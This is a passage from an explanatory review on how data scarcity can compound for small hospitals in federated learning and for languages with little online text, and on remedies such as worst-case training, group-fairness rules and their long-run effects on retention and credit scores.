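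Gao and colleagues compared this method with ordinary federated averaging on records from 11 American intensive-care hospitals and on census data from 51 states, where the task was to predict who has public health insurance. They also tested two established alternatives. The first, q-FFL, gives more weight to participants for whom the model performs badly. The second, Ditto, lets each participant fine-tune the shared model by training it further on local data. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across hospitals or states.

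| Method | Mean accuracy, 11 hospitals | Spread | Mean accuracy, 51 states | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.656 | 0.0427 | 0.702 | 0.0815 |
| q-FFL | 0.657 | 0.0425 | 0.589 | 0.0406 |
| Ditto | 0.631 | 0.0216 | 0.658 | 0.0584 |
| Equal-performance limits | 0.653 | 0.0195 | 0.624 | 0.0384 |

This is a good result for the hospitals, because the spread fell by more than half while the mean fell by only 0.3 percentage points. Accuracy at a hospital one standard deviation below the mean would have risen from 61.3 to 63.4 per cent.

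Among the states, the spread also halved, but the mean fell by 7.8 points. The gap must have narrowed largely because well-served states got worse predictions, which philosophers call levelling down. A state one standard deviation below the mean would have dropped from 62.0 to 58.5 per cent. If the states kept their order and the distribution kept its shape, only those more than 1.8 standard deviations below the mean would have gained, usually one or two states. The third stage forbids harm to other participants, but it starts from the second stage's model, so participants can still do worse than under ordinary averaging.

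The limits on decision bias may explain much of this loss. Two methods that tried to reduce bias but not to equalise accuracy across states had a mean accuracy of about 0.60. Gao and colleagues judge their method's accuracy mainly against such methods, and it compares well with them.

Levelling down would not stop the loop they describe, because a small hospital's future records depend on how accurate the model is for its own patients.

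The experiments also did not test the loop itself, because the datasets stayed the same throughout and no hospital's predictions could affect its later records. The researchers left out hospitals with fewer than 1,500 records, though the argument is mostly about those hospitals. They did not compare the shared model with a model each hospital could have trained alone, and the published averages do not show whether the hospitals with low accuracy were the small ones.

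### Reweighting and fine-tuning

q-FFL-style reweighting may change little when participants differ greatly in size. Suppose the smallest of the three hospitals has a loss of 1.0, the other two have losses of 0.2, and the server multiplies each hospital's weight by its loss. The smallest hospital's weight rises from 1 per cent to about 5. Stronger reweighting would raise it further but would hurt the others more. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, q-FFL made almost no difference to the hospitals and lowered the states' mean accuracy by 11 points.

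Agnostic federated learning goes further and trains for the participant with the worst results. Gao and colleagues object that this narrows only the gap between the best and worst results. They tested a related method, FCFL, but not agnostic federated learning itself. FCFL also focuses on the worst-off participant and limits bias. It came close to their own method on the states, with a mean of 0.629 and a spread of 0.0391, but its spread on the hospitals was wider than theirs, at 0.0272.

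Fine-tuning does not always help when a shared model fits a small hospital badly. Fine-tuning with Ditto lowered the hospitals' mean accuracy by 2.5 points, possibly because the models learned accidental features of small local samples. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* (Jackson, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports better results, using records of 22,234 people with HIV at six sites in Latin America and the Caribbean. Gentle fine-tuning, with the amount chosen by a search, usually improved predictions, though not for every task.

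### What small hospitals gain

Recent medical studies compare a shared model with each hospital's own, which Gao and colleagues did not do. Most find that small hospitals gain the most. In Brazil, using a shared model made of decision trees raised the area under the curve by 0.37 at the smallest hospital, which had 86 patients. Each hospital contributed trees in proportion to its number of records, so the smallest hospital gained this much even though it supplied only about three of the 550 trees.

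The size of that benefit is very uncertain, because the hospital's test set had only about 17 patients. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.09 to 0.63. Wichmann and colleagues found clear gains mainly at hospitals with fewer than 500 patients, and at most hospitals the difference could have been due to chance. With a neural network instead of trees, one hospital's result fell by a statistically significant 0.09.

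Cao, Balczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the limits of localization*, used records of 43,926 heart operations at 23 American hospitals to predict kidney injury after surgery. Each hospital with enough cases trained a model once, and another model learned to combine their predictions. The combined model had an area under the curve of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for the hospitals' separate models. Five hospitals had too few cases to train a model for this task, but the combined model scored above 0.80 at three of them. The largest hospitals gained little from the combined model or did slightly better with their own.

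Cao and colleagues also compared weighting by size with equal weighting. For the most severe injuries, weighting by size gave 0.88 and equal weighting 0.84, probably because the small hospitals' models had seen very few such cases. These figures cover all patients together, so the large hospitals count for most of the result. Still, giving a small hospital more weight can give a badly trained model more influence.

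Simulations with other kinds of data gave similar results. In *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation*, models measured an angle at the base of the spine. At two hospitals with few images, the average error fell from 11.1 and 16.5 degrees with local models to 5.4 and 6.9 with a shared model. At two larger hospitals, it fell less, from 5.9 and 6.5 degrees to 5.1 and 4.9. *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* found that one large site and several small ones could produce a better model than equal-sized sites with the same total data. The paper suggests that the large site's model gives the small sites a better starting point.

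A gap can also narrow without making results worse at the stronger institutions. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) simulated a federation of 25 English blood-donor centres, using a method that personalises the model for each centre. Results improved at 24 centres, and the spread in the area under the curve fell from 0.029 to 0.020. The lowest regional median rose from 0.759 to 0.844 and the highest from 0.876 to 0.909. The weakest centres gained most, although some of that pattern would appear by chance, since a centre with an unluckily low score has more room to rise.

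A hospital's size only partly explains how much it gains from training a model with others. In Jackson and colleagues' simulation, Haiti had 13,456 patients and an epidemic that differed from those in the other countries, and it gained almost nothing. The two sites in Honduras, with 382 and 283 patients, gained much more, though not equally. When the researchers created artificial sites that were very different from one another, each did better training alone. A site with more data is also not always richer, as Haiti had fewer treatment resources than the others.

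As a hospital collects more records, it has less to gain from other hospitals. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) compared local models with one trained at two other institutions. The outside model was generally better when local records were few, but local models did as well once they had several thousand examples to train on. Gao and colleagues excluded hospitals with fewer than 1,500 records, which left out many of those that probably had the most to gain.

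### Federations that ran between real institutions

Most of this evidence comes from researchers who divided existing records by hospital and simulated the exchange. Zhang and colleagues cite a review which found that only about 5 per cent of healthcare studies of federated learning involved real deployment. Their own software was running at five institutions in four countries, but they had not yet trained a model across those institutions.

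Two recent collaborations between real institutions had less encouraging results. In *FedMann* (Sommers, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the American veterans' health system contributed 4,887 cases of a blood cancer and Boston Medical Center contributed 261, so weighting by size gave Boston about 5 per cent of the influence. The model predicted which patients would not receive recommended treatment. On Boston's patients, its area under the curve was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a model trained only on Boston's data. The difference was not statistically significant, but the test included only about 100 Boston patients, too few to reliably detect a moderate gain or loss.

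Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, trained a shared model to outline lesions on brain scans from three sites with 325, 149 and 38 cases. At the site with 149 cases, run by the drug company Roche, the shared model's outlines overlapped less with the experts' than those of a model trained only on that site's data (0.80 versus 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match), although the shared model found more of the lesion tissue. The researchers compared the two models only at Roche's site, so it is unknown whether the site with 38 cases gained.

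These studies suggest that small hospitals do not usually get a worse model by joining. In most of the studies, one round of cooperation narrows the gap. They do not rule out a feedback loop over several rounds, because none of the researchers retrained a model on records that hospitals had produced while using it.

### Hospitals and patients outside the federation

The hospitals with the most to gain from training a shared model may be the least likely to take part unless joining is made easier. *Equitable Federated Learning with NCA* (2025) lists powerful hardware, stable networks and large amounts of energy among the requirements that hospitals in poorer countries often cannot meet. It proposes a much smaller model that can train on cheap smartphones. Sommers and colleagues had staff exchange the models by hand through a shared online folder, which avoids the dedicated servers and firewall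 changes that automated systems need.

Some people are missing from every hospital's records. *An introduction to digital determinants of health* uses the term health data poverty for people's inability to benefit from an innovation because too little representative data exists. Health datasets mostly describe people who use health services often. Paik, Hicklen and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Determinants of Health*, reviewed research on whether this imbalance amplifies existing health disparities. Federated learning combines records that hospitals already hold, so it cannot supply records of people who rarely see a doctor.

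## Languages with little text and whether their gap is closing

Unlike the hospitals in these studies, developers of language models release new versions every few months, so researchers can compare how well successive versions handle different languages. These comparisons are the largest available test of whether a shortage of data compounds.

Roy and Roy (2026) describe the loop in *Structural Silence*, using Bengali as their example. Developers take most of their training text from the web, so languages with more text there get better models. Better models attract more users, research and investment, which improve the models further. For a language with little text, the same process would mean weak models, little use and little new text. Researchers have measured the link from text to model quality and, less firmly, the link from quality to use. The last step, from little use to little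 new text, is still mostly an assumption.

### From little text to little use

In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) tested 53 language models on translation into 29 languages. As a proxy for the amount of training text, they used each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. Average translation scores correlated closely with the logarithm of that share (0.86, where 1 is a perfect correlation). German, with about 6 per cent of the archive, scored 0.88 out of 1, while Fijian, with 0.0001 per cent, scored 0.29. Between those two languages, each tenfold increase in text corresponds to a gain of roughly 0.12, so returns diminish much as they do in speech recognition.

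*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) covered far more languages, 2,660 in all, but tested models only on multiple-choice questions about grammar. The size of a language's Wikipedia and the availability of text collections predicted accuracy better than its location or family did. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o, and none did better than always choosing the most common answer.

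The link from quality to use is weaker. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 countries. In 2025 it was 9.9 per cent in countries whose main language has little text online and 21.3 per cent elsewhere. Most of that difference reflects income, electricity, internet access and age. After adjusting for these, they estimate that language lowered use by 2.1 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.8). Their classification is crude. It counts Chad and the Democratic Republic of the Congo as having plenty of text online, presumably because French is an official language, although many people there speak another language at home.

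People may also respond to a weak model by switching languages. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed 54,841 people's conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. In Asia and Africa, English was more common in these conversations than estimates of how many people know it would suggest. Other languages were generally less than a hundredth as common as English unless models scored at least about 65 on an exam translated into them. Models averaged 41 on the exam in African languages, which hardly appeared in the conversations.

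The threshold of 65 may partly reflect how Daepp and Slaughter chose their sample. They took up to 250 users from each country, which favours languages spoken in many countries. They also left out anyone with fewer than five conversations, so the sample misses people who tried their own language once or twice and gave up. The study cannot show whether people chose English because quality was poor in their own language. Models have also improved in many languages since 2024.

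Like speakers who change their accent for a voice assistant, these users kept supplying data, but in a form that does not help their own language. In the retention loop, they would have left. A developer who trains on chats gets no Swahili text from a Kenyan who writes to the chatbot in English. But most training text comes from the web, where people write for reasons unrelated to chatbots. If the same Kenyan still posts there in Swahili, developers can still collect Swahili text, and the loop largely stops. None of these studies measured whether weak models make people write less in their own language.

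### Counting models on Hugging Face

The main evidence for compounding comes from Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*. They counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, using archived copies of the site from each December since 2020. Languages near the bottom, such as Kwangali in Namibia and Wolaytta in Ethiopia, gained an average of 4.15 models a year, while English gained up to 50,000.

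Occhini and colleagues ranked the languages from most models to fewest and fitted a curve of the form

$$x(k) = \frac{C}{k^{\alpha}},$$

where $x(k)$ is the number of models for the language at rank $k$, $C$ is a constant, and a larger $\alpha$ means a steeper decline. Down to rank 116, $\alpha$ is 0.89, so the language at rank 100 has about an eighth as many models as the one at rank 10. Below that, $\alpha$ is 1.69, and the language at rank 2,000 would have about a fiftieth as many as the one at rank 200. English has about ten times as many models as the curve predicts.

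A curve like this describes how concentrated the models are at one moment, so it cannot show that the rich get richer. Occhini and colleagues planned to treat a statistically significant downward slope as support for that idea, but sorting languages from most models to fewest always produces a downward slope. The slope would also stay the same if every language doubled its number of models, even though the differences between those numbers would double.

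The yearly gains are better evidence. They show that the difference between English and Kwangali grew, but whether the ratio also grew depends on each language's starting figure.

Outside support could also widen the ratio, so a widening ratio would not prove cumulative advantage. With few exceptions, the languages above rank 116 are official languages of states or international bodies. Three Saami languages in Finland have many models for their few speakers, and Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with 31 million. These cases suggest that government support and researchers' interests strongly affect how many models a language has. Occhini and colleagues also found that social conditions, such as education and internet access, predicted the number of models independently of a language's existing AI resources.

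The count is a poor measure of quality, as the researchers point out. A model on Hugging Face is a sign that somebody worked on a language, even if the model barely functions. An extra English model adds little for English speakers, while one multilingual model may serve a hundred small languages. When Occhini and colleagues removed multilingual models and datasets, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for perfect equality and 1 if one language has everything, rose from 0.910 to 0.966. Work on individual languages is therefore even more concentrated than the full count suggests, but speakers of small languages may depend mainly on the multilingual models that were removed.

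### Translation scores in newer models

Burkert and colleagues measured quality more directly. They had a model translate an English sentence into another language and then, in a separate request, translate the result back. Three AI judges compared the two English versions and scored them from 1 to 5, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The judges did not need to know any Fijian, because they only compared English texts. On a sample of 300 translations, the judges' average scores correlated well (0.78) with those of three professional linguists.

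Newer models were much better at the languages with little text. From the earliest models to the latest, the average for these languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for the best-supplied languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85, so the gap fell from 0.49 to 0.34. On the judges' own scale, the average for the languages with little text rose from about 2.3 to about 3.0, where 3 means the core of the sentence survived but something important was lost. The best recent models reached about 0.74 on these languages.

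The gap in scores narrowed, but as Burkert and colleagues note, the best-supplied languages had little room to improve. We can allow for this by comparing how far each group fell short of the highest possible score. Measured against a perfect score of 1, the shortfall shrank by 17 per cent for the best-supplied languages, from 0.18 to 0.15, and by 27 per cent for the others, from 0.67 to 0.49. But a perfect score may be unrealistic, because the test sentences are deliberately hard and the judges marked translations through the best-supplied languages more strictly than the linguists did. If the highest realistic score were 0.90, the best-supplied languages would have made more progress in proportion, with their shortfall shrinking by 38 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the others.

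The trend compares different models by release date, rather than following one system as its developer retrains it. Newer models may do better because they are larger or because they reason before answering, which raised translation scores by 0.05 on average. A bad translation can also score well when translated back into English, for example if the model left difficult English words unchanged. And the benchmark covers only languages with a settled written standard, which leaves out thousands of smaller ones.

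### Help from larger languages

A model can get better at a small language without much new text if it transfers what it has learned from larger ones. A model that has learned from English how a contract works needs only enough Guarani to connect the words and grammar to what it already knows. More English text can therefore improve the model's Guarani, whereas in the argument for the loop it does harm by reducing Guarani's share of the data.

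Misra and colleagues argue that building high-quality datasets is the only solution for low-resource languages. This is too strong, because transfer from other languages can reduce the need for data, though it does not remove it. Maltese, for example, scored about 0.74 in the translation test despite having one of the smallest shares of web text. Burkert and colleagues credit the carefully translated documents and investment that come with being an official language of the European Union. Maltese also shares much of its vocabulary with Italian and much of its grammar with Arabic, so transfer may have helped as well. The benchmark cannot separate the effects of transfer from those of better data or larger models, either for Maltese or for the general trend.

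A model can lose what it learned through transfer from other languages. *Position*, the 2026 paper on model collapse and communities with little data, warns of language drift, in which further training on a narrow task erodes that knowledge.

Some knowledge also seems easier to reach through the local language. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models on questions in English and 13 other languages. On general questions, however, the models did better in English than in any of the others. The disadvantage was largest for Telugu and Nepali, where a model that answered 70 per cent correctly in English would get about 41 per cent right. For Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and French, the figure would be about 58 per cent.

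On questions about local culture, however, the local language had an advantage in 98 per cent of the combinations of model and language, once Zhang and colleagues allowed for the models' general weakness in that language. A model may therefore contain more information about Nepal than its answers in Nepali show, and improving its general skill in Nepali could bring that information out. The advantage was largest for models from the region where people speak the language, which suggests that local training data still matters even when much of a model's ability comes from transfer between languages.

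### Why one gap widens while another narrows

The results from Hugging Face and the translation test are compatible, since Kwangali can fall further behind English in the number of models while a multilingual model gets better at Kwangali. Text production is a third measure, and a single change in technology had very unequal effects on it.

In January 2019, Wikipedia added Google Translate to the tool its volunteers use to translate articles. In *The AI Democratization Paradox*, Zhu and Walker (2026) estimated the effect using differences in when and where the service became available. Within two years, the monthly number of translated articles had risen by 139 per cent. The largest language editions gained three to four times as many articles as mid-sized ones and over ten times as many as the smallest. They also gained more relative to their size, and differences in the quality of Google's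 translations did not explain the pattern. The likely reason is that large editions have more volunteers to choose articles and correct drafts, but Zhu and Walker treat the link between an edition's size and its gains as a correlation.

The table compares the four kinds of inequality.

| What is unequal | Better-supplied languages | Languages with little text | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
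| New models per year | Up to 50,000 (English) | 4.15 on average | Difference widened |
| Translation score, older to newer models | 0.82 to 0.85 | 0.33 to 0.51 | Narrowed from 0.49 to 0.34 |
| Share of people using AI, 2024 to 2025 | 17.2% to 21.3% | 8.5% to 9.9% | Widened from 8.7 to 11.4 points |
| Translated Wikipedia articles after 2019 | Largest gains | Smallest gains | Widened |

The usage figures compare whole countries, so the widening gap may have little to do with language. After adjusting for income and other differences, Misra and colleagues found no significant change in the language gap over the year, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the gap disappeared or doubled.

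Translation quality is the best test of the loop among these four, and languages with little text have been catching up on it. They have done so thus far even though the difference in the amount of text is growing, probably because of transfer between languages and because extra text helps less when a language already has plenty. This could change if the new text in small languages is bad enough to harm the models trained on it.

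### Machine-translated pages in small Wikipedias

According to MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025), machine translations have swamped many small Wikipedia editions. Volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40 to 60 per cent of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. Kenneth Wehr, who took over the Greenlandic edition, began by deleting almost everything in it.

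In the spiral the title describes, bad pages make models worse, and those models then produce more bad pages. The volunteers' estimates are good evidence that the pages exist, but not that any model got worse by learning from them. To find out whether one did, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the pages and test both versions on text written by native speakers.

Zhu and Walker found no general decline in quality. After Google Translate arrived, volunteers deleted a smaller proportion of translated articles, and an automatic quality score rose slightly. But neither measure would reliably detect bad translations in a small edition. With few volunteers, a bad article may survive because nobody has read it. The automatic score is based on features such as length, references and section headings, which a machine translation can copy from the original. The averages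 can therefore look good while some small editions fill up with bad text.

Large Wikipedia editions have problems too, but they have more people to notice them. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* describes an organisation whose contractors pasted articles into chatbots to translate them. Wikipedia editors investigated how the organisation worked.

Developers could use a language model to filter out bad pages before training. It might catch obvious nonsense, but it would probably miss subtler errors that a native speaker would notice. Burkert and colleagues also asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using sentences that linguists had written in each language and chosen for their difficulty. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and models tended to accept bad sentences more than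 they rejected good ones. Scores were much higher, from 0.68 to 0.94, on sentences that the researchers had not picked to fool models.

### How quickly generated text could swamp a small language

Languages with little text are more exposed if generated text accumulates faster in them relative to what people write, and *Position* gives a reason to expect this. How much people have written in a language depends heavily on their resources, but chatbots make writing easy for everyone, so the amount of generated text may come to depend more on population.

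Suppose languages A and B each have 100 million speakers, who have written a billion web pages in A and 10 million in B. If chatbots then generate one page per speaker, the generated pages make up 9 per cent of all pages in A and 91 per cent in B. The paper describes such a difference as plausible but gives no measurements of it. The Copilot data are evidence against it for Africa, at least in 2024, because people who chat in English generate little text in African languages. Machine translation of websites could still produce a lot of text in those languages.

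The paper also describes a dilemma for speakers of small languages. Publishing generated text may contaminate their own data, but if they don't publish it, their language's share of the web may shrink as speakers of other languages publish more. Even a language that keeps its share can lose rare forms. In *Losing our Tail, Again*, Vanmassenhove (2025) reports that the French feminine plural *présidentes* vanished from a translation system's output in an experiment with repeated training.

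The experiment in *Position* offers little support for the paper's argument. The researchers measured the perplexity of sentences in several languages using GPT-2, a small model from 2019 trained mainly on English. GPT-2 predicted English and French sentences more easily than Indonesian and Albanian ones. When the researchers added a few thousand sentences generated by GPT-2, perplexity fell and the languages became harder to tell apart by this measure. They take this as a preliminary sign that collapse would make languages more alike and affect small ones most.

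As in the experiment with biographies, the fall may mean only that a model's own sentences are easy for it to predict. Adding them would lower the average most for languages whose real sentences were hard to predict. The largest shifts were in Swedish and Polish, which have plenty of text online. The experiment measured how predictable sentences were to an existing model and did not test a new one trained on the mixture, so it cannot show whether training on generated text makes later models worse at small languages. The paper acknowledges that model collapse may be a symptom of unequal resources rather than a separate cause of harm.

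### What speakers encounter

Bonaventure Dossou, whose mother speaks Fon, found that a popular AI model described Fon as "a fictional language". Millions of people in Benin and neighbouring countries speak it, according to *The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages*, a 2024 article in The Atlantic. The problems are milder for larger languages, but Bengali, with about 285 million speakers, still makes up less than 0.5 per cent of web content. Roy and Roy compare 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Bengali in one large training collection with 2 trillion of English in another. The ratio is 67 to 1, though this is only a rough guide because the collections are different.

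Roy and Roy argue that a Bengali speaker learning to program has to work out why code failed while also making sense of an explanation in English. They cite an experiment with 294 university students, who learned less when taught in a foreign language. They did not interview Bengali learners, and they assume that general-purpose chatbots will explain things in English.

Chatbots can answer in Bengali, but less reliably than in English. Given the average gap that Zhang and colleagues found for Bengali and Greek, a model that gets 70 per cent of answers right in English would get about 47 per cent right in these languages. A Bengali-speaking learner may have to choose between an explanation that is easier to read and one in English that is more likely to be correct. Bengali can also cost more to process, because models split it into more tokens. In Roy and Roy's example, the error message "list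 index out of range" takes 5 tokens in English and 13 in Bengali.

Many potential chatbot users are not online. In rural Bangladesh, 36.5 per cent of people use the internet, compared with 71.4 per cent in the cities. Most of the country's rural Bengali speakers are therefore missing from chatbot data regardless of how good the models are, and a better online chatbot would not reach them.

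## Which interventions stop the loop

The argument that the loop occurs has four premises, so an operator can try to stop the loop in four places. Each intervention requires the operator to know something different.

| Premise | Intervention | What the operator has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Less data gives a group worse predictions | Worst-case training | Roughly how small the smallest group is |
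| Worse predictions make the group supply less data, or worse data | A fairness rule that equalises whatever drives people away | Who belongs to which group, and why people leave |
| Worse predictions make the group supply less data, or worse data | Deliberate exploration | How uncertain each prediction is |
| The operator retrains on what comes in | A frozen model, or simulation before launch | How decisions change the people they affect |
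| Nothing refills the group's data | Targeted data collection | Which group is short of data, and of what kind |

### Training for the worst mix of examples

Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to protect the worst-served group without knowing who belongs to it. Speech and translation services rarely ask users about their background, and developers may not know in advance which groups need protecting. Worst-case training therefore works with individual examples. It considers every mix the operator could make by giving some examples more weight and others less, up to a limit, and minimises the loss on the worst one, instead of just the loss on the existing mix as average-loss training does.

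This protects a minority because one of those mixes contains only that minority. If a group supplies a fifth of the examples, counting its examples five times and all others zero times gives a dataset of only that group. As long as the limit allows this mix, the group's risk cannot exceed the risk on the worst mix, which training reduces. The same is true of every group at least that large, including groups nobody has thought of.

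Hashimoto and colleagues set the limit, or radius, at

$$r = \left(\frac{1}{a}-1\right)^2,$$

where $a$ is the smallest group's share of the examples. The radius is 16 when $a$ is 0.2, and 81 when it is 0.1. They measure the distance between two mixes by the chi-squared divergence, which here is the average of $(w-1)^2$, where $w$ is the factor by which an example's weight changes. For the group with a fifth of the examples, the distance is $0.2\times(5-1)^2 + 0.8\times(0-1)^2 = 4$. A radius of 16 is therefore more than enough, and by the same calculation would cover groups down to about 6 per cent. The extra margin is safe, but it makes training more pessimistic.

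An operator doesn't have to search through the mixes one by one. For a suitable threshold $\eta$, it can minimise the average of

$$\big(\max(\mathrm{loss}-\eta,\;0)\big)^2.$$

Examples with a loss below $\eta$ then have no effect on training. If $\eta$ is 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.4 contributes nothing, one with a loss of 0.7 contributes 0.04, and one with a loss of 1.5 contributes 1. The method fits easily into ordinary training because the operator only has to change how mistakes are scored.

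Suppose again that users are at −1 and +1, with 90 per cent of them at −1 and the loss equal to the distance. Average-loss training gives an answer of −1, so the majority has a loss of 0 and the minority a loss of 2. With $\eta$ at 1, the only answer that keeps both groups from exceeding the threshold is 0, where each has a loss of 1. Hashimoto and colleagues found that worst-case training gives an answer close to 0 in this example. This roughly halves the minority's loss, but it raises the majority's loss from 0 to about 1 and the average loss from 0.2 to about 1. They defend this kind of trade-off by citing the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society makes its worst-off members as well off as possible. They acknowledge that critics consider Rawls's principle extremely risk-averse.

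### What worst-case training does over many rounds

In the two-cluster simulation that started fair, the smaller group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds on most runs under average-loss training. Worst-case training, set for a smallest group share of 0.2, kept it at about 80 per cent. Even when the minority made up only 1 per cent of the data, its accuracy was about 75 per cent. One line could classify both clusters well here, so worst-case training could help the minority without much loss of accuracy for the majority. Worst-case training also did better in the autocomplete experiment.

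The method can also change which outcomes are stable. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated three groups at the corners of a triangle, again with distance as the loss. Outcomes were stable under average-loss training only when one group dominated the data, whereas the only stable outcome under worst-case training was an equal split.

They also proved that a group's share of users stays above a chosen minimum if its risk stays low enough in every round. Suppose at most 90 per cent of any group's users stay from one round to the next, and one group supplies 30 per cent of newcomers. That group's share will not fall below 20 per cent as long as at least 85 per cent of its members stay each round. But worst-case training does not guarantee 85 per cent retention, because even the lowest worst-case risk the model allows may be too high. The researchers also say it is hard to check in practice whether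 a group's risk is low enough.

### Bad data that looks like a minority

The method's main weakness is that it cannot distinguish people whom the model serves badly from examples that are wrong. Suppose 5 per cent of a speech dataset comes from a minority with a loss of 1, and another 2 per cent has wrong transcripts and a loss of 3. In average-loss training, the two groups contribute similar amounts to the loss, 0.05 and 0.06. With a threshold of 0.5, the minority contributes 0.0125 and the wrong transcripts contribute 0.125, ten times as much. Training would then mostly fit the model to the errors. An attacker could exploit this by planting examples on which the model has a high loss.

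An operator could discard the examples with the highest losses before training. This works if the errors have higher losses than the minority's examples, but if the minority's losses are highest, the operator discards examples from the people it wanted to protect. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data. Later work on federated learning met the same conflict, because rules that guard against faulty contributions can leave small centres with little benefit.

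Worst-case training may also concentrate on a few members of a well-served group who have very high losses, instead of on a group whose members all have moderately high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore advise against using it for loans, criminal justice or admissions, where the people it prioritizes may not be those who have suffered historical discrimination.

### Fairness rules that leave the retention loop running

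When an operator does know who belongs to which group, it can require its decisions to treat the groups equally in some respect. Whether this keeps both groups in the data depends on the respect chosen. Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, added such rules to the retention model. In each round, an operator sets a cut-off score for each of two groups to minimise the average loss, subject to the rule. The researchers compared four rules:

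- the same cut-off for both groups
- the same acceptance rate, also called statistical parity
- the same false positive rate, meaning the share of unqualified people who are accepted
- the same average loss

The first three can leave the loop running because they restrict the two cut-offs without specifying where they should be. Suppose a clinic screens two groups for a disease with a perfect test. Twenty per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B have the disease, but the clinic must diagnose the same share of each group. Either rate would satisfy this rule, but the average error is lowest when the clinic uses the larger group's rate for both. If A is larger, the clinic diagnoses 20 per cent of each group, which is accurate for A but tells a tenth of B's members that they have a disease they don't have. If B is larger, it diagnoses 10 per cent of each, which is accurate for B but misses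 half of the cases in A.

Suppose also that 90 per cent of correctly diagnosed patients return each year but only half of the others do, and that each group gains 1,000 new patients a year. With A in the majority, 90 per cent of A's patients and 86 per cent of B's return each year. Group A settles at 10,000 patients and group B at about 7,100, even though both gain the same number of new patients and the clinic follows its fairness rule every year.

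Zhang and colleagues call the general requirement for this loop the monotonicity condition. It holds if, whenever a group's share of users rises, the operator's next decision makes that group's members more likely to stay and the other group's members less likely to. They proved that under this condition, a share that begins to rise or fall keeps moving in the same direction if the groups start in proportion to their arrivals and are growing. They also proved that the condition holds for each of the first three rules when errors drive people away and the distributions of scores are fixed and suitably shaped. The group sizes eventually settle, as they do in the clinic.

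The gap can grow faster if decisions also change people's characteristics. Zhang and colleagues proved this in two cases, when the group members who suffer more errors leave and when they try to improve their scores. Both results require the characteristics to change slowly compared with the group sizes.

Equal loss avoids the problem when loss is what drives people away. Both groups then have the same retention rate, so their long-run sizes match their shares of newcomers. In simulations with many combinations of arrival rates, equal loss produced this result. Under the other three rules, one group usually came to dominate, even when more newcomers arrived from the other. With equal acceptance rates, a slight change in arrivals could completely change the final mix.

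The right rule therefore depends on why people leave. Someone who applies for a loan may care about getting it, not about whether the bank predicted repayment correctly. If rejection drives people away, equal acceptance rates would keep the groups in proportion, but equal loss might not. Zhang and colleagues give a method that uses a model of people's behaviour to find the decisions that keep long-run group sizes closest to their shares of arrivals. Operators rarely have such a model, and the autocomplete workers showed that users' reactions may not follow the loss that training minimises.

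Requiring equal loss also doesn't limit how high the loss can be. An operator can satisfy the rule by serving the larger group worse, as partly happened when researchers equalised accuracy across American states in a federated model. Both groups might then shrink, even though their proportions would stay the same.

### Loans that lower later credit scores

A fairness rule can also affect the quality of a group's data. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied a lender whose decisions change applicants' credit scores. A borrower who repays gains points, and one who defaults loses them. If a score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default, the expected change for a borrower with a repayment chance of $\rho$ is

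$$75\rho - 150(1-\rho).$$

A loan raises the borrower's score on average only if the probability of repayment, $\rho$, is above two thirds. A loan to someone with a 60 per cent chance of repaying lowers that person's score by 15 points on average.

The table follows an imaginary group with five equally large bands of applicants. The lender approves the safest band first and then works downwards.

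| Share of the group approved | Repayment chance in the last band approved | Expected score change in that band | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | +18.8 | +14.3 |
| 60% | 60% | −15.0 | +11.3 |
| 80% | 40% | −60.0 | −0.8 |
| 100% | 20% | −105.0 | −21.8 |

Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve. If the lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, it breaks even at a repayment chance of 83 per cent, so it would approve only the top band. A fairness rule that raised approvals to 40 per cent would cost the lender money but improve the group's scores. Raising approvals to 80 per cent would leave the group worse off than approving nobody, and could give the next model more records of default from a group that already had many.

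"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" proves that requiring equal acceptance rates or equal true positive rates (the share of people who get a loan, among those who would repay) can make a group's average score rise, stay the same or fall. In some cases, equal acceptance rates lower the average while equal true positive rates do not. Under a mild assumption, maximising profit never lowers the average, because defaults cost the lender enough to deter it from lending to the riskiest borrowers. Tests of the model on American credit scores from 2003 gave results in line with the theory.

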